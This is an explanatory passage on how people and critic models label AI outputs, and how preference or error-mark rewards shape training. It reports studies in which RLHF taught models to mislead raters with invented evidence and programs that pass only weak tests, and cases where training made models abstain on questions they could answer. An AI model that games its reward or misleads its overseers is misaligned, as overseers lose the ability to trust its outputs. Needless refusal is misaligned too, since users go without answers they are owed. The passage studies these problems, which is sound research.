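The number of errors people report depends heavily on who they are. *Error Span Annotation* introduced a shorter alternative to MQM, in which raters mark errors without naming their type, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. The marking step is meant to prime raters, so that they have the errors in front of them when they choose a score.

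To test the method, the researchers also repeated the MQM evaluation of the same English-to-German translations from WMT 2023. The original professionals had marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new ones, who also had experience with MQM, marked 0.53. Two groups using the new method marked 0.45 and 1.00. The two MQM groups therefore differed from each other by more than the new MQM group differed from either group using the new method. Knowing that raters are professionals evidently isn't enough for a developer to predict how closely they will read.

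Despite finding so few errors, the new MQM group agreed with the original group about which of two systems was better in 95% of comparisons, and so did one of the groups using the new method. A ranking of systems averages over hundreds of segments, so missed errors have little effect on the ranking if they affect all systems equally. They matter much more if a developer treats unmarked text as correct.

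Under the new method, rankings based on raters' overall scores agreed better with the original evaluation than rankings calculated from their marks, so the scores contained information that the marks did not. A developer who asks raters to find errors should therefore probably ask for an overall score as well, which adds little work.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that highly skilled translators covered 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked using Error Span Annotation, while WMT's raters covered only 21% of the translators' marks. Other people using the same method covered 52%. These figures suggest that WMT's raters missed many errors, but overlap alone can't prove it, because someone who highlights most of a text will cover nearly everyone else's marks, including the mistaken ones.

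Raters' expertise is harder to assess when they only choose the better answer, because they don't mark errors that others can check. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 people. They required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming. Raters could search the internet and had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. The researchers reported agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, which is far above the figures from translation.

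But Wang and colleagues calculated this figure after keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely, so it describes the filtered dataset rather than how well specialists agree. Filtering can also remove the judgement of the only person who noticed an error. The company that supplied the raters may also have affected the results. One company's raters mostly called an answer "better" or "much better", while the other's more often judged a pair to be close. Wang and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, although the second company's questions may also have been easier.

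### What people read before they choose

An expert can't catch an error in a passage they never read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recorded what people looked at while making preference judgements. The researchers blurred two chatbot answers and the conversation that led to them, and 300 crowdworkers moved a mouse over the text to reveal it. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged every pair.

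On average, people paused on 55% of the words in the answers. Much of the skipping is normal, because readers pass quickly over words like "the". But the skipped words were concentrated towards the end of the answers, especially in the answer that people later rejected. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected answer and 15.6 in the chosen one, although the rejected answers were slightly shorter.

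People often seem to have made up their minds before they finished reading. They reread something in 54% of trials, and returned to the answer they chose more often than to the one they rejected (38.4% against 25.4% of trials). De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a last check on the answer people already preferred. Such a check could catch an error in that answer, but it won't lead them to reconsider one they rejected after a weak opening.

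This reading pattern would favour answer A, because its only false claim comes last. A rater who stops after the fifth claim has read five true statements in a confident tone. C's hedge also comes at the end, so a rater who stops early would see no difference between A and C.

Overall agreement was 0.25, similar to agreement in the translation studies. Raters who agreed had read about the same share of the text as raters who disagreed, so skimming didn't seem to reduce agreement. But two raters who both skip the end of an answer can agree while missing the same error.

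Using the mouse made reading slower and less natural, which may have led people to stop early. The answers also came from a 2022 dataset, and the researchers left out the longest ones. Most importantly, nobody marked errors, so the study can't show whether people asked to find every error would read to the end.

### Separating the question from pairing, expertise and time

Song and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison of the effects of the question and of pairing. For each pair of translated segments, they checked whether two methods produced the same result, either a winner or a tie. The figures are averages for the two languages.

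| Methods compared | What differs | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single-text marking and paired marking | Number of texts shown | 63.5% |
| Paired marking and paired choice | The question | 62.8% |
| Single-text marking and paired choice | Both | 55.4% |

Changing the question or the number of texts had about the same effect on individual verdicts, and changing both had a larger effect. Nobody repeated a method with the same people, so some of the disagreement in every row must be ordinary inconsistency. The useful result is the difference of about 8 percentage points between the last row and the others.

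The question mainly determines what raters can record in their labels. There is little evidence that asking them to find errors gives them the knowledge or patience to do so. The crowdworkers who checked facts for Hosking and colleagues had a list of errors and were allowed to search, but they still missed most factual errors.

Showing raters two texts together makes their judgements more consistent and can expose a fault that only one text contains, though raters may mark fewer errors overall. In Freitag and colleagues' study, rater expertise changed the system rankings far more than marking errors did. For a developer with a limited budget, finding careful raters who know the subject seems like a better first step than rewriting the question.

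The effect of time is the least certain, because none of these studies varied it alone. Raters in Zouhar and colleagues' study spent less time on each segment when they saw several translations, but they also had more to compare. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) provides the best evidence that a second look helps. Even expert raters produced better ratings when they revised an earlier set of error marks instead of starting from nothing, whether those marks came from people or an automatic system.

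## Raters who are shown errors found by a model

The automatic systems in that study were critics, models that read a text and list what may be wrong with it. A rater working with a critic accepts, rejects or edits each item on its list, then adds any faults the critic missed. For answer A, a critic might flag "until 1926" and list Meighen's departure from office as December 1921. The rater can then look up the date without first having to suspect that it is wrong.

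The rater can now catch a fault either by accepting a correct flag or by finding something the critic missed:

share of faults caught = h × a + (1 − h) × u

Here h is the share of real faults that the critic flags, a is the share of those flags that the rater accepts, and u is the share of the unflagged faults that the rater finds without help. Suppose a rater working alone finds 31% of faults. If a critic flags 70% and the rater accepts 90% of the correct flags, the rater catches 72% of all faults if they search for the rest as carefully as before, and 63% if they don't search at all.

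Even 63% is twice the unaided figure, but if the critic never flags wrong dates, a rater who relies on it completely will catch none of them instead of 31%. Relying on the critic can also increase false marks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences are faulty, the critic also flags 20% of the sound ones, and a rater who relies on it accepts 40% of those false flags. That rater marks 32 real faults and 76 false ones, compared with 15 and 63 for a rater with d′ = 1 and c = 1 working alone.

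### Early tests on summaries and code

OpenAI researchers first tested critics on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human-written critiques. They asked paid raters to list every fault they could find in summaries of one aspect of a passage. Some raters also saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. For some of the summaries, the writers had planted a hard-to-detect flaw and recorded what it was.

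Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them, and took about as long either way. The writers judged 71% of the critiques from raters with help to be valid, and 73% of those from raters without help. Raters with help wrote more critiques, so the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

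The critiques also made raters harsher. Raters found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. A developer who started showing raters critiques halfway through a project could mistake the lower ratings for a decline in the model.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) described CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that critiques code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

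For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code themselves. They reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

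Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They also reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT produced by itself. In one example, the request was for a function that opens files only inside a certain folder. CriticGPT correctly identified that the code would accept a folder with a similar name, but it also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, though the request hadn't called for anything else.

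The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases. The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped, because raters with critiques saw only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and some may have accepted a false critique.

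### Finding more faults and inventing more

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. CriticGPT has a search setting that controls this trade-off. The search makes the critic quote a passage of the answer, which forces it to comment on something. It samples four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats the process until it has 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest total:

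total = reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

The reward model here predicts how highly contractors would rate the critique. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0, and one with five comments, some of them doubtful, scores 0.4. The longer critique ranks higher if λ is above 0.2. Raising λ therefore works much like lowering a rater's criterion. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced between two and five quoted passages on average.

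Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off than CriticGPT alone at any of these settings, because they removed some of the invented bugs without losing many real ones. But the researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best labels for training, since finding out would require training a separate policy at each one.

Neither OpenAI study showed that a critic helps raters answer a preference question. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by people made raters' comparisons more accurate, but the gains from the model's critiques were too small to distinguish from noise. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a programming problem, only one of which passed its tests. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code, and critiques made no significant difference. The problems were so hard that the critic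 couldn't spot the bugs either, so a better critic might well have helped.

### Marks already on the page

Translation researchers have tested critics by having them highlight possible errors before raters see the text. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, used a critic based on GPT-4. Professional translators who started from its highlights ended with 1.63 marks per segment, compared with 0.45 for those who started from clean text. This increase is hard to interpret because unaided professionals had differed by more than that on the same translations.

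The researchers also garbled a phrase in some translations and left it unhighlighted, to see whether raters would look only at what the critic highlighted. Translators with highlights elsewhere in the text caught the garbled phrase 71% of the time, and those with no highlights caught it 56% of the time. That is good evidence that raters don't rely completely on the highlights, but one of the garbled phrases was "squirrels are never", which is far easier to notice than a wrong date. Translators with highlights scored the garbled version below the original translation 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those without, so noticing the fault didn't always affect the score.

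In 88% of the segments where the critic highlighted no errors, translators added none. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan take this as a sign that the critic misses little, but the translators may have trusted it. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* gives a reason for doubt, because the two automatic markers it tested covered only 36–49% of the errors marked by one group of people and 33–44% of those marked by another.

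Raters also accept some marks that are wrong. *MQM Re-Annotation* planted false marks on words that none of three earlier raters had considered faulty. Professional translators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German. One translator kept 78.8%, so planted marks could help a developer identify raters who accept almost anything. The translators had marked the same segments before, so some of the benefit of starting from a critic's marks may have come from the second reading.

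*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that, by October 2026, critic models agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other on some translation tasks. This is a modest standard because people agree much less when they have to mark detailed errors.

### When correcting takes effort

Rejecting a critic's mark may take one click, but adding a missed error means finding it, highlighting it and perhaps explaining it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how this kind of effort affects what people report. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some wrong. One group had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to reject it.

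People who had to supply the right figure accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. The effect was weak, and their accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). They seem to have needed stronger evidence before rejecting a figure, rather than to have been careless. If raters behave the same way, requiring an explanation for each error mark would remove some false marks but also some correct ones.

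People's knowledge mattered much more. They caught 82% of figures with a typing error, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count, even though the rules were on the screen. People with a more favourable view of AI let more errors through, and a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Everyone in the experiment saw AI suggestions, so the results don't show how many errors they would have caught without them.

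### False faults from model judges

Having to supply a correction reduced false rejections in people, but models respond differently. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked five models whether each program met its requirements. The models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain their verdict and fix any fault than when they only had to answer yes or no. The request for a correction may act as a hint that there is something to correct.

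*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes the same tendency and a partial remedy, in which the model first lists what the program has to do, then checks the code against each item. This resembles the step-by-step scenarios that helped students find faults in software requirements.

Long explanations can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI models checked other AI systems' work on compliance tasks, where the evidence needed to catch an error was always visible. Detailed records of how the work was done led some of the checkers to reject correct work but didn't make them miss errors, which was a change in their criterion rather than their sensitivity.

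Models also make mistakes when they compare answers, often failing to prefer the one that fixes an error. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, such as a reversed cause and effect, then had a model revise each answer twice, once with feedback about the error and once without. In 205 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, a stronger model acting as judge preferred that revision 54.6% of the time. When a smaller model wrote the revisions, the figure was 80.9%. With feedback from real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%, but these are less reliable because human checkers often disagreed about which revision had solved the problem.

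Nobody appears to have given one model the same answers under both instructions and compared its mistakes. The existing results suggest that a model told to find faults may invent them, while a model told to compare answers may overlook a real fault because it prefers something else about the answer. They don't show which instruction does more damage.

### Extra help or shared blind spots

A critic is most useful for errors that are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as the wrong date in A. Saunders and colleagues found a clear benefit for errors of this kind. A critic should also help with rare errors, because it doesn't lose accuracy through boredom, as a rater might after a hundred sound sentences. It can still be biased towards reporting too many errors or too few.

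The danger is greatest when the critic and the policy have learned the same error, such as that Meighen governed until 1926. The critic then won't flag the date, and the rater may assume it is correct. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs of such an overlap. A model picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could also fix the error without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it couldn't. In the translation study, the pre-filled marks favoured a translator built on GPT-4, the same model as the critic.

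*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns of a similar overlap between doctors and the AI models that act as their second readers. A developer could use a critic from a different model family. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested AI reviews of scientific manuscripts, suggests that two different models may do better together than either does alone, even if one is poor at checking numbers.

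What the rater sees also matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters may always defer to an AI that gives them a persuasive explanation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ways to avoid this on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority verdict of human raters was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human raters did better, with 71.3% correct against the AI's 60.5%.

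Using the human verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the raters also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. For answer A, showing only the evidence would mean giving the rater a list of prime ministers instead of a warning that the date is wrong.

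Even this form of help stopped working as the raters gained practice, and showing them the AI's conclusions began to make them less accurate. So a developer would have to keep testing raters with and without the critic, on errors the critic is known to miss.

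## How each question can reward the wrong behaviour

The errors that raters and critics miss matter more once a developer trains a model on the labels. Training pushes the model towards answers that score well, and an answer that contains an unnoticed error, or says too little to be wrong, can score as well as a correct one. People usually worry that preference questions reward unnoticed errors and that fault-finding questions reward saying too little. Each worry depends on several premises, some much easier to defend than others.

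### How choices could reward convincing errors

The argument against preference questions goes like this:

1. Raters miss some errors.
2. When they miss an error, they often like the answer better than a more careful one, because it sounds more confident or more complete.
3. The reward model learns this liking along with everything else in the labels.
4. Training makes highly scored answers more common.

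If all four premises hold, training will increase the errors that raters miss and that come with something they like.

Missed errors alone would not have this effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are sound, 10% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a hidden one. Raters notice 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hidden ones, and each error they notice lowers the reward by 2 points. The answers with hidden errors are also written in confident prose, which adds 0.4 points. The average reward is 0 for a sound answer, −1.6 for one with an obvious error and +0.2 for one with a hidden error.

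Given the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ sets the size of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With τ = 0.5, training has this effect:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 80% | 84% |
| Answers with an obvious error | 10% | 0.4% |
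| Answers with a hidden error | 10% | 16% |
| Answers in which raters notice an error | 9% | 2% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters accept | 55% | 88% |

The model has improved a little, but raters would think it had improved a great deal. Without the 0.4 for confident prose, hidden errors would fall to about 8% instead of rising to 16%. Raters would still accept 86% of the wrong answers, because training removes the obvious errors first. So the claim that training makes errors harder to spot depends only on the first premise and the last two. The claim that training produces more hidden errors also requires that raters like something that comes with hidden errors.

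There is good evidence that raters miss errors, and some that assertive writing makes them miss more. Raters also seem to choose some answers for their length or flattery. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each choice in a public Anthropic dataset helped or harmed a reward model's performance on trusted comparisons, in which the better answer was concise or free of flattery. People reviewed 100 of the choices that the method had flagged and judged 47 to be mislabelled. The share in the whole dataset is probably much lower, since the method was designed to find bad labels. A rater who likes long answers also doesn't necessarily reward false ones.

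### What training for approval did to raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on people. They trained small language models on two tasks and measured how well raters could judge the output before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, then argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers already knew the correct answers to the reading questions and had a full set of tests for the programs.

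Thirty-five raters had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and the researchers paid them more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the models on three rewards. One reading reward imitated people who had judged answers and their arguments one at a time, without a time limit. Another imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, imitating how students had checked programs in a pilot study.

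| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Raters' wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, single judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, choices between two answers | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, raters approved more outputs, although the share that were correct barely increased. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from easier questions dropping out.

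The raters seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the reading task, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 24 points, while total approvals rose by only 6.0 and 9.4 points. If the raters had simply become readier to approve anything, they would have approved more of the right answers too, and the total would have risen further. They weren't making less effort either. They used the full three minutes on reading answers, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

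Training changed the models' mistakes. Before training, a model might argue for one answer and end up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, a program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a student tried.

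The best evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem comes from also training the models on true correctness. The models then got more answers right, and false approvals rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This comparison used 160 of the 250 questions in each task.

The study is weaker as evidence against preference questions specifically. Only one of its three rewards came from people choosing between answers, and false approvals rose about as much when the reward came from judgements of single answers. Wen and colleagues also did not train a model on error marks. They suggest testing whether training on marks like those Wu and colleagues collected would lead to a smaller rise in false approvals.

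Three minutes is also far too short to read a passage of that length, so raters had to rely on the model's argument. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. The result should worry a developer whose raters can't check the answers, but it applies less to raters with a good source and enough time. The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters, and current models would make fewer mistakes on these tasks.

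Later results from RLHF are mixed. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) included RLHF as a baseline in training two small models to answer factual questions. When the models had no documents to consult, the average share of wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 62.5% in one model and from 53.1% to 57.8% in the other. When they had documents, it fell from 46.5% to 45.6% and from 54.1% to 49.6%. AI judges graded the answers, so these figures don't measure whether the remaining errors had become more convincing to people.

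RLHF can remove some falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which RLHF reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. That fits the invented example, because raters can recognise many such errors.

### How error marks could reward silence

When raters are asked to find errors and only errors lower the reward, a model can get a perfect score by saying nothing. This argument assumes that raters mark errors, that they don't mark silence, and that a model can learn through training to say nothing.

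Let p be the chance that a claim is right. Suppose a correct claim earns 0, a wrong one earns −1 and leaving the claim out earns 0. Then:

expected reward for making the claim = −(1 − p)

When raters only look for errors, adding a claim lowers an answer's expected score unless the claim is certain to be correct, in which case the score stays the same. An answer therefore never gains from including a claim, however useful the claim would be to the reader.

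A developer can fix this by rewarding correct claims. If a correct claim earns 1, a wrong one earns −λ and leaving it out still earns 0, the expected reward is p − λ(1 − p). That is above zero when:

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should make a claim only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 3, the threshold is 75%. With λ = 0, any chance of being right is enough.

The developer could instead charge for omissions. If a correct claim earns 0, a wrong one costs 1 and a missing one costs m, making the claim is better when 1 − p is less than m, or:

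p > 1 − m

A penalty of 0.25 for an omission gives a threshold of 75%, the same as λ = 3. Rewarding a true claim and penalising its omission give the model the same incentive. They differ in practice because a rater can see a true claim on the page but has to think of a missing one.

The three answers about Canada show how much the rule matters. Suppose the model is 90% sure of each of the first five claims in A and C, 40% sure that Meighen held office until 1926, and certain of B's two claims. A hedged claim scores zero, and in the last row B loses 0.5 for each of the two names it leaves out.

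| Reward rule | A (states the date) | B (gives no names) | C (hedges the date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1, wrong 0 | **4.9** | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Right 0, wrong −1 | −1.1 | **0.0** | −0.5 |
| Right 1, wrong −1 | 3.8 | 2.0 | **4.0** |
| Right 1, wrong −3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | **3.0** |
| Right 0, wrong −1, missing name −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.0 | **−0.5** |

Bold figures mark the best answer under each rule. A is best under the rule that ignores errors, B under the rule that counts only errors, and C under all three rules that balance errors against content.

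B and C would still tie on a simple count of faults, but only because C's five claims happened to be true. Across many questions, a model that makes five claims per answer, each with 90% confidence, will average one false claim every two answers. Training on errors alone would therefore teach it to give answers like B. The model could also score zero by keeping all six claims and hedging each one, which would leave the reader unsure what to believe.

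### Grading that rewards guesses

The first row of the table resembles how developers grade models on most ability tests. A correct answer earns a point, and a wrong answer earns the same as "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading is one reason models keep making things up. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

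Such errors begin before any rater is involved. A model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, so it must have learned the date from its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach it to admit when it doesn't know. But on a test that marks answers only right or wrong, a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that knows the same facts but abstains.

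"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, has an AI grader score answers from 1 to 10, which is closer to a rater's overall judgement. Under its instructions, the grader may still score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer with some made-up content.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question. For a threshold t, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point at 50% and 9 at 90%. (They print a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.) A model given the threshold could be cautious about medicine and guess more freely in a quiz, whereas one that has to infer a hidden penalty can only settle on a compromise. They acknowledge that the proposal suits short answers better than long ones, because a long answer can be wrong to different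 degrees.

Kalai and colleagues made a theoretical case, whereas Wei and colleagues trained models under different grading rules. In their main method, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. They also tried giving abstentions −1, the same as an error, as well as −0.5 and +0.5.

These rules imply different thresholds for answering. If abstaining earns a, answering is better when p − (1 − p) > a, which means p must be above (1 + a)/2. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had documents to consult.

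| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The training method explains why abstention nearly vanished in the second row. It samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When abstaining earns −1, "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong guess, so training never reinforces it, and it scores below average whenever one of the sampled answers is right.

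In the table, each increase in the reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers, but the loss of right answers grew. Going from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of right ones. Going from 0 to +0.5 removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of right ones. About 63% of the answers lost in that last step would have been right, as expected if the model gave up answers it was 50% to 75% sure of. Whether that makes the model evasive depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the reader.

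The balance also varied with the model. When the other model Wei and colleagues trained, from the Qwen family, answered without documents, its wrong answers fell from an average of 61.4% to 12.9%, and its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. Most people would accept that trade-off, but some of the new abstentions replaced answers the model could have got right.

A cruder method, used as a baseline, caused much worse evasion. The researchers took questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts and trained it to copy "I don't know" as the answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, the resulting model abstained 91.3% of the time and got only 2.4% right, whereas the model had got 83.0% right before this training. The model trained on the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% of the same problems and got 84.6% right. The baseline model learned to abstain by copying answers, not from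 penalties for errors, so its result doesn't confirm the argument about error marks. But it does show that a model trained to abstain on one kind of question can also abstain on another kind that it could have answered.

### What happens when raters do the grading

Wei and colleagues could compare each answer with a known correct one. Raters often have no such list, and their mistakes change the thresholds.

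Raters looking for errors can also penalise a model for not answering. They do notice refusals. The crowdworkers who checked answers for Hosking and colleagues agreed with each other much more about refusals than about factual errors (0.94 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). Instructions can also tell raters to count omissions, as those of Wu and colleagues did. A model that always said "I don't know" would soon lose reward under such instructions.

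Partial silence is harder to catch because B doesn't refuse anything, so a rater would have to ask what else the answer should have contained. Hosking and colleagues saw something similar when they told models to write cautiously. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the other cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. A model can already stay silent in several ways, some of which look like ordinary short answers, so training doesn't have to create the behaviour.

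Missed errors weaken the penalty. Suppose a correct claim earns 1, a marked error costs λ, and raters notice only a share s of the errors. An unnoticed error then earns 1 as well, and the threshold for making a claim becomes:

1 − 1/(s(1 + λ))

With λ = 3, the threshold is 75% if raters notice every error and 50% if they notice half. If they notice a quarter or fewer, the threshold is zero or below, so even the wildest guess is rewarded. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found at most about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary texts. At that rate, a 75% threshold would require a penalty of 19 instead of 3. Asking raters to find errors can therefore also reward convincing errors, a failure that people usually blame on preference questions.

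A larger penalty isn't a safe remedy, because raters also mark some true claims as errors. If raters made no mistakes, the rule that subtracts 1 point for a marked error and 0.25 for an omission would reward a model for including only claims it is more than 75% sure of. But a rater with d′ = 1 and c = 0 marks 31% of true claims, so even a claim the model is certain of loses 0.31 points on average. Omitting it loses only 0.25, so the model does best by making no claims.

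If the same rater has a criterion of 1, they mark 31% of false claims and 7% of true ones. Under the same rule, the model should now make any claim that is more than about 24% likely to be right. Only the amount of evidence the rater wants before marking an error has changed, but the first set of labels would train a model to say nothing and the second would train it to guess.

If the reward only penalises errors, missed errors reduce the expected penalty for a false claim, but making a claim never scores higher than saying nothing. The separate penalty for moving away from the starting model would slow the drift towards silence, and a second reward for completeness could stop it.

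These calculations treat raters' mistakes as random. If raters mark hedged claims more often than confident ones, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers appeared to do, C loses its advantage under every rule in the table about Canada. The policy would then do better by stating the date without a hedge or leaving it out.

### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they could have abstained. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge with 3,000 open-ended questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

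In late 2026 the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in that set of results, but its rate was much higher. It got 68% of its answers right and had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong and its hallucination rate was close to 69%. Wrong answers count towards the rate even if the model was confident in them, so not all of these were guesses in the ordinary sense.

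A low rate doesn't by itself make a model more useful. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which together imply that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher share of right answers.

Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants as many right answers as possible. Gemini 4 Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone looking up a drug dose would consider a wrong answer far more harmful than that.

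Rankings have begun to count such tests differently since Kalai and colleagues wrote. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of its main index to accuracy on this test and another 5% to avoiding wrong answers. For a model that gets 60% of questions right, gets 10% wrong and leaves 30% unanswered, an extra guess now raises the index only if it has at least about a 65% chance of being right, whereas any guess would have helped under accuracy alone. The index still grades HLE-Diamond, another test of knowledge and reasoning, only as right or wrong.

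These rates don't show which question a company asked its raters. The models also differ in knowledge, reasoning time before answering and other training. The rate depends partly on knowledge, because a model with more knowledge has only the hardest questions left to get wrong. To link a model's guessing to its labels, a developer would have to train the same starting model on different labels and compare the results.

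## Models trained on marked errors

Wu and colleagues ran an experiment close to this. They trained T5-large, a small language model, to imitate 1,000 human-written answers to questions. They then trained one copy on error marks and another on choices between answers. The same raters provided both kinds of label using the same Wikipedia passages. Because the raters looked for errors in both tasks, the comparison tests the labels and how they were used in training, rather than the effect of asking raters a different question.

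### From marks to rewards

Raters often disagreed about where an error began and ended. But two raters agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 83% of the time on whether a shorter stretch of text was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Wu and colleagues therefore ignored the exact boundaries and scored whole sentences for factual errors and sub-sentences (cut at commas and semicolons) for relevance.

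During training, the factual reward model gives +1 at the end of each sentence if it predicts no error, and −1 if it predicts one. The relevance model does the same at the end of each sub-sentence, and the completeness model gives one score at the end of the answer. The reward for each token, the small piece of text that the policy adds at each step, is:

reward = Σ (weight × score, for each segment that ends at this token) − β × log(P_now / P_start)

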